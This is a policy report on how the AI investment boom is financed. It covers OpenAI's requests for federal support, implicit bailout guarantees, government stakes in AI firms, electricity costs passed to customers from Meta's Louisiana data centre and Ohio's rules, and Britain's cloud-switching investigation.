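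The most exposed companies are independent developers, start-ups and specialists such as CoreWeave, whose $104 billion of signed contracts is only worth what its customers can pay. If these companies failed, the hyperscalers would be the strongest buyers, and lenders would hold many of the sites. Newcomers could buy cheap chips and run open models on them, and some would probably do well. But they would find it much harder to win customers who had already built their systems around a hyperscaler, and a bankrupt developer's customers would most likely go to whoever bought it. Competition authorities could block the largest purchases unless the only alternative was closure, and a government might rescue a developer before it was sold.

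The record supports Wheeler's condition about acting first, and it shows that the speed of the response varied widely. In 1935, three years after Insull's collapse, Congress passed a law to break up utility combinations. Railway customers waited from 1873 until the early 1900s for effective limits on rates, and by then the seven groups controlled the track.

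## OpenAI, federal guarantees and government shareholdings

If an AI company could not pay its debts, the government could pay them and keep the company from closing or being sold to a richer competitor. Lenders know this, so even the chance of a rescue can make a company's borrowing cheaper years before it gets into trouble. In November 2025, OpenAI was in a public dispute over whether it had asked the US government for such help.

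### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House's science and technology office on 27 October 2025 (Lehane 2025). Most of the letter concerned electricity. Lehane wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. In 2024 the United States had added 51 gigawatts and China 429. He also asked for a wider tax credit and for a package of grants, loans and loan guarantees, two requests that people later confused.

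On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help it pay for chips. She mentioned a "backstop", a promise to cover lenders' losses, and answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment. The same day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had "muddied the point", as AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports. On 6 November Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States.

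In a March 2025 letter, Lehane had already asked the same office for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to support companies building AI infrastructure. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the request in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

| Date (2025) | Support | Who would get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 March, letter | Tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" | Companies building AI infrastructure |
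| 27 October, letter | The 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories, extended | Chip suppliers, makers of grid parts and AI servers, and AI data centres |
| 27 October, letter | Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees | Manufacturers, for example of metals, chip materials and grid equipment |
| 5 November, interview | A federal guarantee | Lenders who finance chips (retracted the same day) |

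OpenAI did not ask in October for guarantees on its data centres. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, got this wrong in her first letter, published on 18 November. She wrote that OpenAI wanted guarantees or grants that could prop up its investments in commercial data centres (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Her second letter, in January, quoted the request more exactly.

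But Altman's denial was narrower than it seemed, because it did not withdraw the request for a tax credit, which would have gone directly to data centres. If the whole cost of an $8.2 billion campus qualified, a 35 per cent credit would be worth almost $2.9 billion. The government would give up that money whether or not the project failed, whereas a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower defaults. Friar's remark and the March letter were closer to what Warren feared.

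David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to the uproar by saying that there would be no federal bailout and that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that White House officials also indicated they were not considering guarantees for AI infrastructure loans. Warren asked Sacks whether anyone had prepared "an explicit or implicit backstop", and her office says the White House never answered.

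In January Warren asked Altman about OpenAI's finances. The company had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and she calculated that it would fall up to $300 billion short even if it met its own sales targets. Her estimate is rough. It counts $1.1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2033 but leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027. It also treats all revenue as available for computing, although OpenAI must pay staff too, so the true gap could easily be larger. Warren also asked how much government guarantees would save OpenAI in interest.

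### What a guarantee is worth before any rescue

Friar said in her interview that a guarantee would "really drop" the cost of the financing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a project's price that lenders will cover, according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). Suppose lenders will normally advance 70 per cent of the price of a $10 billion data centre, leaving the developer to find $3 billion. If a guarantee persuades them to advance 90 per cent, the developer needs only $1 billion per data centre and can build three with the original $3 billion.

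The saving on interest is easier to calculate. If a company owes $100 billion and a guarantee lowers its interest rate by two percentage points, the company saves $2 billion a year without the government paying anything or rescuing it.

An *implicit guarantee* works the same way without a promise. Lenders expect the state to rescue a firm because its failure would do too much damage, which is what people mean by "too big to fail". Lenders charge for the losses they expect. If they think a company has a one in 25 chance of defaulting each year, and that they would lose half their money if it did, they need two extra percentage points of interest to break even. If they are sure of a rescue, they need none. If they think a rescue is as likely as not, they need only one, and the company with $100 billion of debt still saves $1 billion a year.

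A safe company gains little from an implicit guarantee, because lenders already charge it little for risk. The riskiest borrowers gain the most, so the guarantee rewards companies for borrowing more than they could otherwise afford. It also favours large companies, because lenders may expect the government to rescue a developer with hundreds of millions of users but won't expect it to rescue a start-up with forty staff, which then has to compete while paying more to borrow.

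Official denials do not remove an implicit guarantee. Before 2008, lenders accepted lower interest from the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they expected the government to rescue them if they failed, although it had not guaranteed their debts. In 2008 it rescued both. Lenders have to guess what officials will do in a crisis, when officials will be under different pressures than when they issued the denial. Weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". He did not mention a rescue and may have been arguing against regulation, but a lender could still infer that the government would step in.

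How much of this benefit AI companies already receive is hard to tell, because nobody can observe the rate they would pay if a rescue were impossible. The largest hyperscalers would gain least, since their older businesses already let them borrow at low rates. OpenAI and the companies that borrow to build for it have more to gain. There is some evidence that investors are not relying on a federal rescue. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to supply OpenAI with computing, which it would have had little reason to do if everyone expected the government to pay.

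### The arguments over a rescue

Matthew Scherer argues at length against a bailout in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. He observes that governments usually defend bailouts by saying that the company is important, because it is very large, strategically vital or likely to drag others down, and that it deserves help, because it is basically sound or the victim of an outside shock. He argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that a technology company's failure would not spread the way a bank's does, and that other policies would deal better with the harm from a crash.

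Scherer's claim about strategic importance no longer holds. In May 2026 Lehane (2026) asked congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute", a government-controlled reserve of chips, data centres, power and technicians that he compared to the national oil reserve. OpenAI has an interest in the government buying more computing, but Lehane was right that AI models had become much better at attacking and defending critical computer systems. The White House had also just approved $9 billion to help intelligence agencies catch up on AI.

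Sacks's better reply to the strategic argument was that the country can need AI without needing any particular AI company. The leading developers are close enough in quality that if one failed, the government could use another. This reply works when a single company fails through its own mistakes, but much less well in a general revenue shortfall, when several independent developers could fail together, leaving the hyperscalers to take their place.

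That possibility is the best argument for a rescue. A developer might be sound in the long run but unable to renew its loans during a panic, and selling it to Google or Microsoft would permanently make the industry more concentrated. Government agencies and hospitals might also depend on its models. These are good reasons for the government to lend enough to keep the servers running while a bankruptcy court finds new owners, but poor reasons to repay the company's lenders in full or save its shareholders, because the models would work just as well after both had taken their losses.

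The economic argument is harder to dismiss, even though, as Scherer notes, AI companies have no depositors who can all withdraw their money overnight. He reports that American shares are worth more than 210 per cent of a year's national output, compared with 150 per cent at the peak of the dot-com boom, and that about 60 per cent of Americans own some. If share prices fell by a quarter, households and funds would lose wealth equal to about half a year's output. Many people would spend less, so even companies that had never bought an AI chip would lose sales.

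Adam Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* article *No AI company is too big to fail* that Congress should say now that it will not pay for a collapse. He worries mainly about the lenders. He recalled that officials had said the problems in the subprime mortgage market were contained before asking Congress for a bailout in 2008. The average American family lost a third of its wealth between 2007 and 2010. He thinks billionaire investors may be assuming that the government would rescue them again, though he offers no evidence of this.

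Schiff points out that banks, insurers and pension funds are also financing data centres, often through special-purpose companies that hide who would bear the losses. This makes his promise harder to keep, because a future Congress could easily refuse a few billionaires but would find it much harder to refuse retired teachers whose pension fund had bought the debt. His advice that regulators act before a crisis to limit the risks banks and pension funds take would do more than the promise to make a refusal believable.

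Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026) reported that House progressives urged Congress in October to reject AI bailouts. Schiff plans a Senate resolution to the same effect, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). A later Congress could still approve a rescue, but a recorded vote would make that more embarrassing for members who had voted against one, and lenders might take some notice.

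### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

In the same month, the government intervened in an AI company without spending anything. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and until then its only chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026. According to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026), he left after reports of several affairs, one with a woman whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset.

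Investors reacted fairly calmly to the resignation itself. Nvidia's shares fell 13 per cent when trading opened, but by midday the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had recovered its losses, according to AFP's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia had already lost about $1.7 trillion, over a third of its value, since a record high in October, and the scandal can explain only part of that. But the following week Nvidia fell almost 23 per cent and the American market had one of its worst weeks since 2008, according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026).

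On 23 November the board brought Huang back. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value, the largest one-day gain any company has made, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7 per cent. The index was worth about $61 trillion in March, according to the Open Markets Institute. If it was worth roughly the same in November, Nvidia's gain accounts for about a third of the rise.

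The remaining two-thirds came from other companies. CoreWeave rose 22.3 per cent, and Caterpillar, which sells construction equipment to data-centre builders, rose 7.2 per cent after losing 15 per cent the week before.

The week of falling prices is weaker evidence of dependence on Nvidia than the one-day rise, because investors were also worried about regulation, borrowing costs and a bubble. But the rise had other causes too, since share futures were already up before the news about Huang, and Oracle made its funding announcement the same day. The rebound recovered only a little over half of the previous week's losses, and the main indexes still ended November lower, according to *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* (Revell, 2026).

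Huang's absence did not change what Nvidia's chips could do or how they were made, but Nolan reports that some investors feared Nvidia would invest less in other AI companies, and support them less, without him. Nvidia finances some of its own customers, so they depend on its continued funding as well as its chips. These investors evidently thought that funding depended a good deal on Huang.

Less than a week before it reinstated Huang, the board had rejected his offer to return. President Trump told CNBC that his intervention had been "very important" in changing the board's mind. Nvidia said it had received input from senior levels of the government and was therefore confident that Huang posed no national security risk. The board had not finished its own investigation into whether he had been the target of foreign spies, and said the investigation would continue.

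The administration may have been right about the risk. But Trump had also written that the country needed Huang to ensure the success of "the American economy". A government that wants Huang to help share prices recover is badly placed to judge whether he is a security risk. The board's position is weaker too. Dismissing the chief executive is the main thing directors can do about misconduct at the top, and Nvidia's directors have now seen how much it costs and who may overrule them. They have set up a committee on national security and begun looking for a compliance chief, but both will have to supervise Huang, who returned within a fortnight of his dismissal.

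Lenders could take some encouragement from the episode, which suggests that the president will act to protect a company on which share prices depend. It does not show that he would spend public money to do so, since Nvidia was profitable and needed none.

### Government as shareholder

The American government has also been buying shares, although the administration did not need a shareholder's vote to influence Nvidia's board. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and in his October letter Lehane praised the government's investment in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. Reported talks in 2026 covered government stakes in AI developers, including 5 per cent of OpenAI.

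The main argument for such a stake is that if taxpayers bear part of the risk through tax credits, guarantees or an expected rescue, it is fair for them to get part of the profit. A guarantee exposes them to losses without giving them any of the gains, whereas shares rise in value if the company succeeds. Warren asked Altman whether OpenAI would share the gains from any government support with taxpayers. The Open Markets Institute gives OpenAI's value as $840 billion, which would make a 5 per cent stake worth $42 billion.

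The value of this bargain depends on what happens to AI. If AI becomes transformative and people lose wages to it, the shares would give the public an income from whatever replaced their work, though 5 per cent of one company would be a small amount when divided among more than 300 million people. If spending on AI collapses, the shares could be worth almost nothing just when the government is being asked for help.

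A government shareholding could make a rescue of the company more likely, because ministers would have to explain the loss of a public investment. Lenders would expect ministers to want to avoid that, and might charge the company less interest as a result. The company might therefore find it worthwhile to give the government shares. The public would receive a share of the profits but also take on more of the risk.

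The amount of money involved is a fairly weak reason to accept the usual objection that a government cannot fairly regulate a company it partly owns. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost a 5 per cent shareholder $4.2 billion, which is very little compared with the federal budget. The government already takes 21 per cent of American companies' taxable profits, a much larger interest than a 5 per cent shareholding, and few people think this makes regulation impossible.

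Unlike a government shareholding in one company, the tax applies to every company. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, officials would have a reason to favour OpenAI when they awarded contracts, set export controls or ruled on mergers. Competitors would suspect favouritism even when there was none. OpenAI would gain a powerful ally, and the government would gain influence over a service that more than 800 million people were using every week by October 2025.

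The government could avoid some of this by holding shares without votes, taking them in all the large AI companies on the same terms, and putting them in a fund that ministers do not control. That would remove most of the reason to favour one company over another. The pressure for a rescue would remain, because a fund that owned part of every large AI company would lose heavily in a general collapse, and the people who received payments from it would want the government to prevent one.

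## Who pays for a data centre's electricity if demand falls short

When a utility builds power stations for a data centre that later closes or shrinks, its other customers may have to finish paying for them through their electricity bills. Households and businesses can therefore end up paying for part of an AI bust without Congress voting for a bailout.

### How customers pay for a power station

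In much of the United States, a utility has a monopoly on supplying electricity in its area, and a state commission sets its prices. The utility raises the money for a new power station and, if the commission approves, recovers the cost from all its customers over the station's life, often 30 years or more. Each year their bills cover running costs, part of the building cost, and a return for lenders and shareholders on the part not yet repaid.

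Suppose a group of plants costs $3 billion, lasts 30 years and earns an average return of 7 per cent a year on the cost not yet repaid. In the first year, customers pay $100 million of the building cost and $210 million in returns. In the sixteenth year, with half the cost repaid, they pay $100 million and $105 million. If the utility built the plants for a data centre whose contract ends after 15 years, the remaining customers still owe $1.5 billion, plus about $840 million in returns over the next 15 years.

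They would not necessarily lose all of that, because other customers may need the electricity, and plants that are half paid for could be a fairly cheap way to supply it. The loss, known as a *stranded cost*, is the money spent on capacity that nobody needs.

The utility has a reason to build more, because its shareholders earn a return on the construction spending that the commission allows it to recover.

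### Meta's gas plants in Louisiana

Meta announced in December 2024 that it would build a data centre in Richland Parish, in the poor, rural north-east of Louisiana. On 20 August 2025 the state's elected Public Service Commission voted 4–1 to let the utility Entergy Louisiana build three gas-fired power plants for it. The plants will have a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts and were expected to cost $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

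Laidley, a Meta subsidiary, signed a 15-year electricity contract with options to extend it to 30 years. Entergy will spread the cost of the plants over 30 years. The commission's consultants said that Laidley's minimum bills would cover the full cost of the three plants during the contract. Laidley would owe a fee for leaving early, but the fee would not cover all the remaining costs. Entergy and the commission's staff had asked Meta for a fee that would, without success. Lane Sisung, one of the consultants, agreed that other customers might have to pay for the plants after the fifteenth year. "I do believe that's a possibility; I don't believe it's a likelihood," he said (Muller 2025, *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*).

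The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, opposed the deal. About 28 industrial companies, including ExxonMobil, Dow and Shell, also opposed it because they feared they would end up subsidising Meta. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) records that Walmart and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, signed the settlement that the commission approved. Commissioner Davante Lewis had supported the data centre but voted against the deal because there was too much he could not verify.

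The electricity contract was confidential, and Entergy did not publish how much Meta would contribute. Entergy claimed the right to change the contract without the commission's permission, though it had to report any changes. Neither Meta nor Laidley was a party to the case, so objectors could not formally question them. The commission's judge was due to deal with the objections and make a recommendation by October. After reaching the settlement, Entergy asked the commissioners to vote in August instead, and they did.

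### Who stands behind the contract

In October 2025 Meta announced that funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 per cent of the data centre. A new company, Beignet, borrowed about $27 billion for the project and became Laidley's owner. Meta rents the building on four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. Miller (2026) argued in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* that the 15-year contract had become "no protection at all" and asked the commission, on behalf of two of the objectors, to investigate whether Meta or Entergy had misled it.

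Laidley's electricity contract is separate from the lease, so it still owes 15 years of minimum bills whoever occupies the building. Meta also guaranteed part of Laidley's obligations, and selling a subsidiary does not normally cancel a guarantee. But the guarantee is capped, and without Meta's rent Laidley might have no money. Miller could not establish whether Entergy or the bondholders would have the first claim on whatever was left.

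Investors are better protected than electricity customers. If Meta leaves and selling the building doesn't repay the bonds and Blue Owl's investment with a profit, Meta must make up the difference. The electricity customers, who did not choose to invest, have only the capped guarantee. The commission declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

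### Seven more plants

In April 2026 Entergy applied to build seven more gas plants for an expansion of the data centre. The contract would last 20 years, which is an improvement, but Arbaje (2026) points out in *Meta Hides Data Center Info* that Entergy would recover the cost of three of the plants over 32 years. Entergy expects customers to have repaid about 75 per cent of the cost of the plants and their batteries by the end of the contract, leaving roughly $3.4 billion unpaid by Arbaje's estimate. If Meta leaves sooner, Entergy can ask to keep the plants as "retained generators" and charge everyone else for them. Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the groups opposing the plants, but most of these figures come from Entergy's own application.

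Entergy calculates that its other customers will gain. It expects $30.4 billion of revenue over 20 years against $28.5 billion of costs, a benefit of about $1.9 billion, or $991 million if Meta does not renew. The smaller benefit would disappear if costs rose by 3.5 per cent. The estimated cost of the first three plants and their power lines has already risen from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion. Meta's minimum bill is supposed to cover construction, so Meta might pay for much of an overrun, but nobody can check this without seeing the contract. The minimum bill does not cover fuel or pipeline capacity, which Entergy charges to all its customers. *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Entergy had signed pipeline contracts for all ten plants by November, although the commission had approved only three.

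Entergy also wants to buy Cottonwood, an existing gas plant in Texas. Entergy's chief executive denied that any single customer was behind the purchase, and the company had forecast a shortage before Meta arrived. But Sisung found that the size and timing of Meta's demand were the main reasons for the near-term shortage. On 4 December, after months of controversy, Meta agreed to pay another $331 million (Mckendry, 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). Under the settlement, a typical household's bill would rise by $3.60 a month in the first year instead of $7.27.

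The commission is due to vote on 16 December. If it approves, the objectors and the commission's staff will have roughly halved the first-year increase, so the ordinary remedies still do some good. But in 2025 an Entergy executive, Larry Hand, told the commission that the first three plants would change bills by "plus or minus one dollar or so". Customers now face a larger increase from a purchase that wasn't part of that case.

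### Ohio's minimum bill

Ohio's regulators chose a public rule for all large new data centres instead of a private contract with one. On 9 July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio voted 5–0 to adopt a settlement that the utility AEP Ohio reached with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. New data centres larger than 25 megawatts must now pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The previous minimum was 65 per cent, according to the law firm Vorys. The terms last up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up, and AEP Ohio also requires proof that the owner can pay and charges an exit fee.

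Suppose a data centre signs up for 100 megawatts and uses only 20, and that the lines and substations built for it cost $1 million a month, or $10 for each kilowatt it signed up for:

| Minimum payment | Megawatts billed | Data centre pays per month | Left for other customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 65 per cent | 65 | $650,000 | $350,000 |
| 85 per cent | 85 | $850,000 | $150,000 |

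On paper, Ohio's rule protects customers less than Meta's contract, which covers the full cost of the plants for 15 years. It also stops before the equipment wears out. But AEP Ohio mainly has to recover the cost of its wires, because competing companies own the power stations and bear much of the risk of building too many. Its rule is also public and applies to every newcomer, so a company cannot use its size to negotiate a weaker guarantee in private. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement. According to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), their alternative would have shifted more of the cost to households.

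### Thirty gigawatts that became 5.6

Before the rule, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30 gigawatts, roughly three times the peak demand of all its existing customers. When the company asked for commitments, the first step was to pay for an engineering study, and developers were willing to do so for only about 13 gigawatts. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for about 5.6 gigawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*.

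Requesting power used to cost developers very little, so they could ask several utilities at once and build wherever they got an answer first, or ask before they had a tenant. If AEP Ohio had expanded its grid to supply all 30 gigawatts requested, its customers could have paid for power lines to data centres that were never built.

Some of the missing 24 gigawatts may have been real demand. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the rule pushes data centres to generate their own power, since an on-site gas turbine takes 12 to 18 months to install, while a grid connection can take four to five years. Some developers may have gone to other states. But if they left because they would not promise to pay for 85 per cent of what they had requested, their departure probably protected AEP Ohio's other customers too.

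Manufacturers say AEP Ohio's 13-gigawatt forecast of data centre demand was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Even if nobody builds the data centres, a higher forecast raises what customers across the region pay power stations to be available. The dispute has reached Ohio's Supreme Court.

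Other states are also trying longer commitments. In 2025 Virginia's largest utility proposed a 14-year minimum contract and an exit fee for its biggest new users, according to the research institute EPRI. In October 2026 Louisiana's governor announced a framework that requires companies to make written commitments, including protecting existing customers, to get the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. Logan Burke, who runs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, says the state still has no clear legal way to enforce them.

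### What a company can ask for before it builds

A company that has not yet chosen a site can get concessions by threatening to go elsewhere. Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center* cites Citigroup analysts as saying that Louisiana's commission sped up its 2025 decision after Entergy argued that delay might send Meta to another state. When Lewis asked Hand why Entergy had not invited competing bids to supply the power, as it normally would, Hand answered, "To get Meta and meet their timelines, we needed to move fast."

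Officials can't easily tell whether a company's threat to build elsewhere is serious, because only the company knows what other sites it has. Sites with enough power are scarce, so Louisiana may have had more bargaining power than it used. This is harder to judge because developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which stop them from comparing offers or telling residents which company is coming. When Entergy first asked to build gas plants for the Louisiana data centre, Floodlight could not name the customer in *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center*.

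Secrecy continued after Meta announced the project. In August 2026 the commission's judge ordered Meta to substantiate its figures on jobs and electricity demand. The commissioners voted 3–1 to overrule the judge, according to *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026). A day earlier, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) had reported that Hand twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, including one supporting Meta's project. It is not unusual for companies to send regulators draft wording, but these regulators were supposed to be judging Entergy's requests.

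Tax breaks are worth a lot to data centres because most of what they buy is equipment. A 200-megawatt campus contains $5.6 billion of computing equipment, so each percentage point of sales tax a state waives saves the owner $56 million, with further savings whenever the owner replaces the chips. Entergy also sought about $237 million of property-tax relief over ten years for the grid upgrades, according to The Hayride's *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* (2026).

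The companies reply that the state gets a good deal. Supporters of the project expect up to 500 permanent jobs, and the local commissioner said his district had waited a long time for anything like it. The governor's framework asks companies to contribute to local tax bases, and a $10 billion project may bring a poor parish extra revenue even with tax exemptions. Meta says it is covering its costs. Entergy estimates that its other customers will gain $2.65 billion over the life of the agreements (Shreveport-Bossier Journal, *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement*, 2026), and in August 2026 it announced that data-centre payments had begun to reduce bills (Entergy, 2026).

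Some of this is probably true. A large customer that covers the cost of serving it spreads the grid's fixed costs over more electricity, which can lower everyone's bill for as long as the customer stays. The jobs are a weaker argument. Investing $10 billion for 500 jobs works out to $20 million per job, and Meta has called the jobs "operational" without guaranteeing that they will be permanent.

### If the boom ends

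If AI progress stopped tomorrow, Meta could keep using the data centre, and Laidley would still owe its minimum bills. Entergy's other customers would face the same risk when the contract ended.

If investors lost their money, the threat to build elsewhere would be much weaker, because few companies would be building anywhere. But a company that already had a data centre could gain leverage. In the earlier example, customers owe $205 million in the sixteenth year. If the data centre's owner offers to stay but pay only $80 million of that, the other customers must pay the remaining $125 million. If they refuse and it leaves, they must pay the full $205 million, unless someone else needs the power. The power plants cannot be moved, and hardly any other customer could use that much electricity at short notice, so a regulator would have good reason to accept the discount.

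The owner's leverage would depend on the rest of Louisiana's economy. Entergy expects demand from gas-export terminals, steelworks and petrochemical plants to grow, and if it does, the state could let Meta leave. The danger is greatest if the AI bust causes a general recession, because those industries would then need less power too.

Most households cannot switch utilities, so their main protection is the commission. Regulators can refuse to let a utility charge customers for imprudent spending, even after the money is spent. In 2019 South Carolina's commission stopped a utility from charging customers for $1.962 billion spent on an abandoned nuclear project, because the utility had withheld important information. Louisiana's commission has the same kind of power, but it has declined to investigate Meta's financing or make Meta substantiate its forecasts. Voters can replace the commissioners,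 though the new ones would still have to decide who pays for plants that are already running.

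## Cloud computing and the cost of leaving a supplier

A business that rents computing can choose among several suppliers and may leave when its contract ends. However, the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, found in its *Summary of final decision* (2025) that fewer than 1 per cent of customers change cloud supplier in a year. Many organisations also get their AI through these suppliers, so whatever ties them to a cloud supplier can also tie them to its AI.

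### How much a customer will put up with

Suppose a customer plans three years ahead and would pay a one-time cost of 60 to switch suppliers. Its current supplier charges 115 a year, and an equally good competitor charges 100. Switching would save 45 over three years but cost 60, so the customer stays. It would leave only if the price difference were more than 20 a year, so the supplier can charge up to 120 without losing it.

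How far ahead a customer plans matters as much as the cost of moving. If moving costs 60, a customer that plans six years ahead will tolerate an extra charge of at most 10 a year, while one that considers only this year's budget will tolerate up to 60. Customers can also stay much longer than they planned. If the extra charge is 19 a year, a customer that keeps planning three years ahead will find staying cheaper than moving each time (57 against 60). After nine years it will have paid 171 to avoid a cost of 60.

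In their 2007 survey of the theory of switching costs, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain why locked-in customers aren't necessarily worse off. Suppliers know that a customer will be profitable later, so they compete for new customers with discounts. If competition is fierce enough, the early discounts roughly equal the later overcharging. AI sold below cost, for example with the help of the capital subsidy that Kshirsagar and Chen describe, is a discount of this kind.

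The discounts are poor protection if the customer does not foresee the later price, or if smaller suppliers can't afford to match them. In a government agency, the official who accepts the discount may leave before the price rises. A discount also compensates only for higher prices, but a customer that can't easily leave must also accept a worse product, new terms, or a supplier that obeys a hostile government.

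### What makes moving expensive

Customers of cloud and AI suppliers face several costs when they move:

- **Data transfer fees.** Suppliers charge for taking data out of their cloud, which they call egress. The CMA found that the fees weigh most on smaller customers and on those that store a lot of data.
- **Proprietary tools.** Each supplier has its own databases and interfaces, so programmers must rewrite software that they built around them.
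- **Software licences.** A company that has bought Microsoft's server software usually can't take its licences to Amazon's or Google's cloud.
- **Staff training.** Engineers who know one cloud have to learn another.
- **Security approvals.** The customer must set up logins and permissions again, and a bank or hospital may need its security team and its regulator to accept the new supplier.

The customer may also have to pay for both systems during the move. An organisation that uses AI has further work to do, because its staff have written instructions and tests for a particular model and connected that model to their records.

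But AI also makes it cheaper to change supplier. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, to reduce the engineering work involved "at least to a degree". Amazon and Microsoft have also begun to support common standards for connecting AI agents to their clouds. Agents have improved greatly since the CMA gathered its evidence, so the cost of rewriting software has probably fallen already. Better agents can't, however, change licence terms or make a regulator approve a new supplier.

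### What the British investigation found

The CMA began its cloud investigation in October 2023 and announced its decision on 31 July 2025. It concluded that competition was not working well. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic computing, storage and networking in Britain and the European Economic Area. Google came third with 5 to 10 per cent.

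According to the CMA's *Appendix H*, investigators counted customers who had switched by finding those whose spending with one supplier had fallen by 85 per cent in a year, then searching for the same names in other suppliers' records. This method could miss a customer that moved gradually or signed the new contract under another company's name. The true rate may therefore be somewhat higher, but switching would still be rare even if the rate were several times higher.

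Satisfied customers stay too, so a low switching rate does not prove lock-in, but the CMA's evidence on profits supports it. For several years, Microsoft and AWS had earned returns from cloud services well above their cost of capital. Normally, competitors would undercut suppliers earning such returns, and customers would move. Some of those returns may have come from efficiency, but many customers also told the CMA that the costs of moving, or of using several clouds, outweighed the benefits.

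The investigators decided that discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount were not harming competition, because other suppliers could match them profitably. They reached a similar view of the free credits that large suppliers give new customers, but said these could become harmful if the credits grew. They also found that in 2025 AI had not changed competition much and played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, but they expected it to matter more later.

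The CMA criticised Microsoft's software licences most sharply. Many companies depend on Windows Server, SQL Server (a database program) and Microsoft's office software, and can run them on other companies' clouds. Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of these products than it charged some of its own cloud customers at retail, and AWS and Google passed at least part of the cost on to their customers. The CMA thought the licences at least partly explained why customers used certain Microsoft products far more on Microsoft's cloud than elsewhere.

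In its response to the provisional decision, Microsoft said that Amazon and Google could still compete profitably and that the CMA had produced no representative evidence of harm to customers. The point about harm still applies to the final decision, which did not estimate how much customers had lost. The CMA said only, as an illustration, that if prices were 5 per cent too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. Its price comparison for Windows Server also covered only customers who brought their existing licences to Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft said it couldn't separate out the figures for the others, according to the CMA's *Appendix T*. The finding that Microsoft can disadvantage its competitors is well supported, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

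### What the regulator has done since

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board chose to rely on voluntary changes. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

Customers who leave AWS or Microsoft now have 180 days to move their data out free of charge, up from 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft, and they qualify even if they move only one service. Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than the supplier's cost to move data between them. Both companies agreed to write these terms into British customers' contracts. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, which saves customers engineering work.

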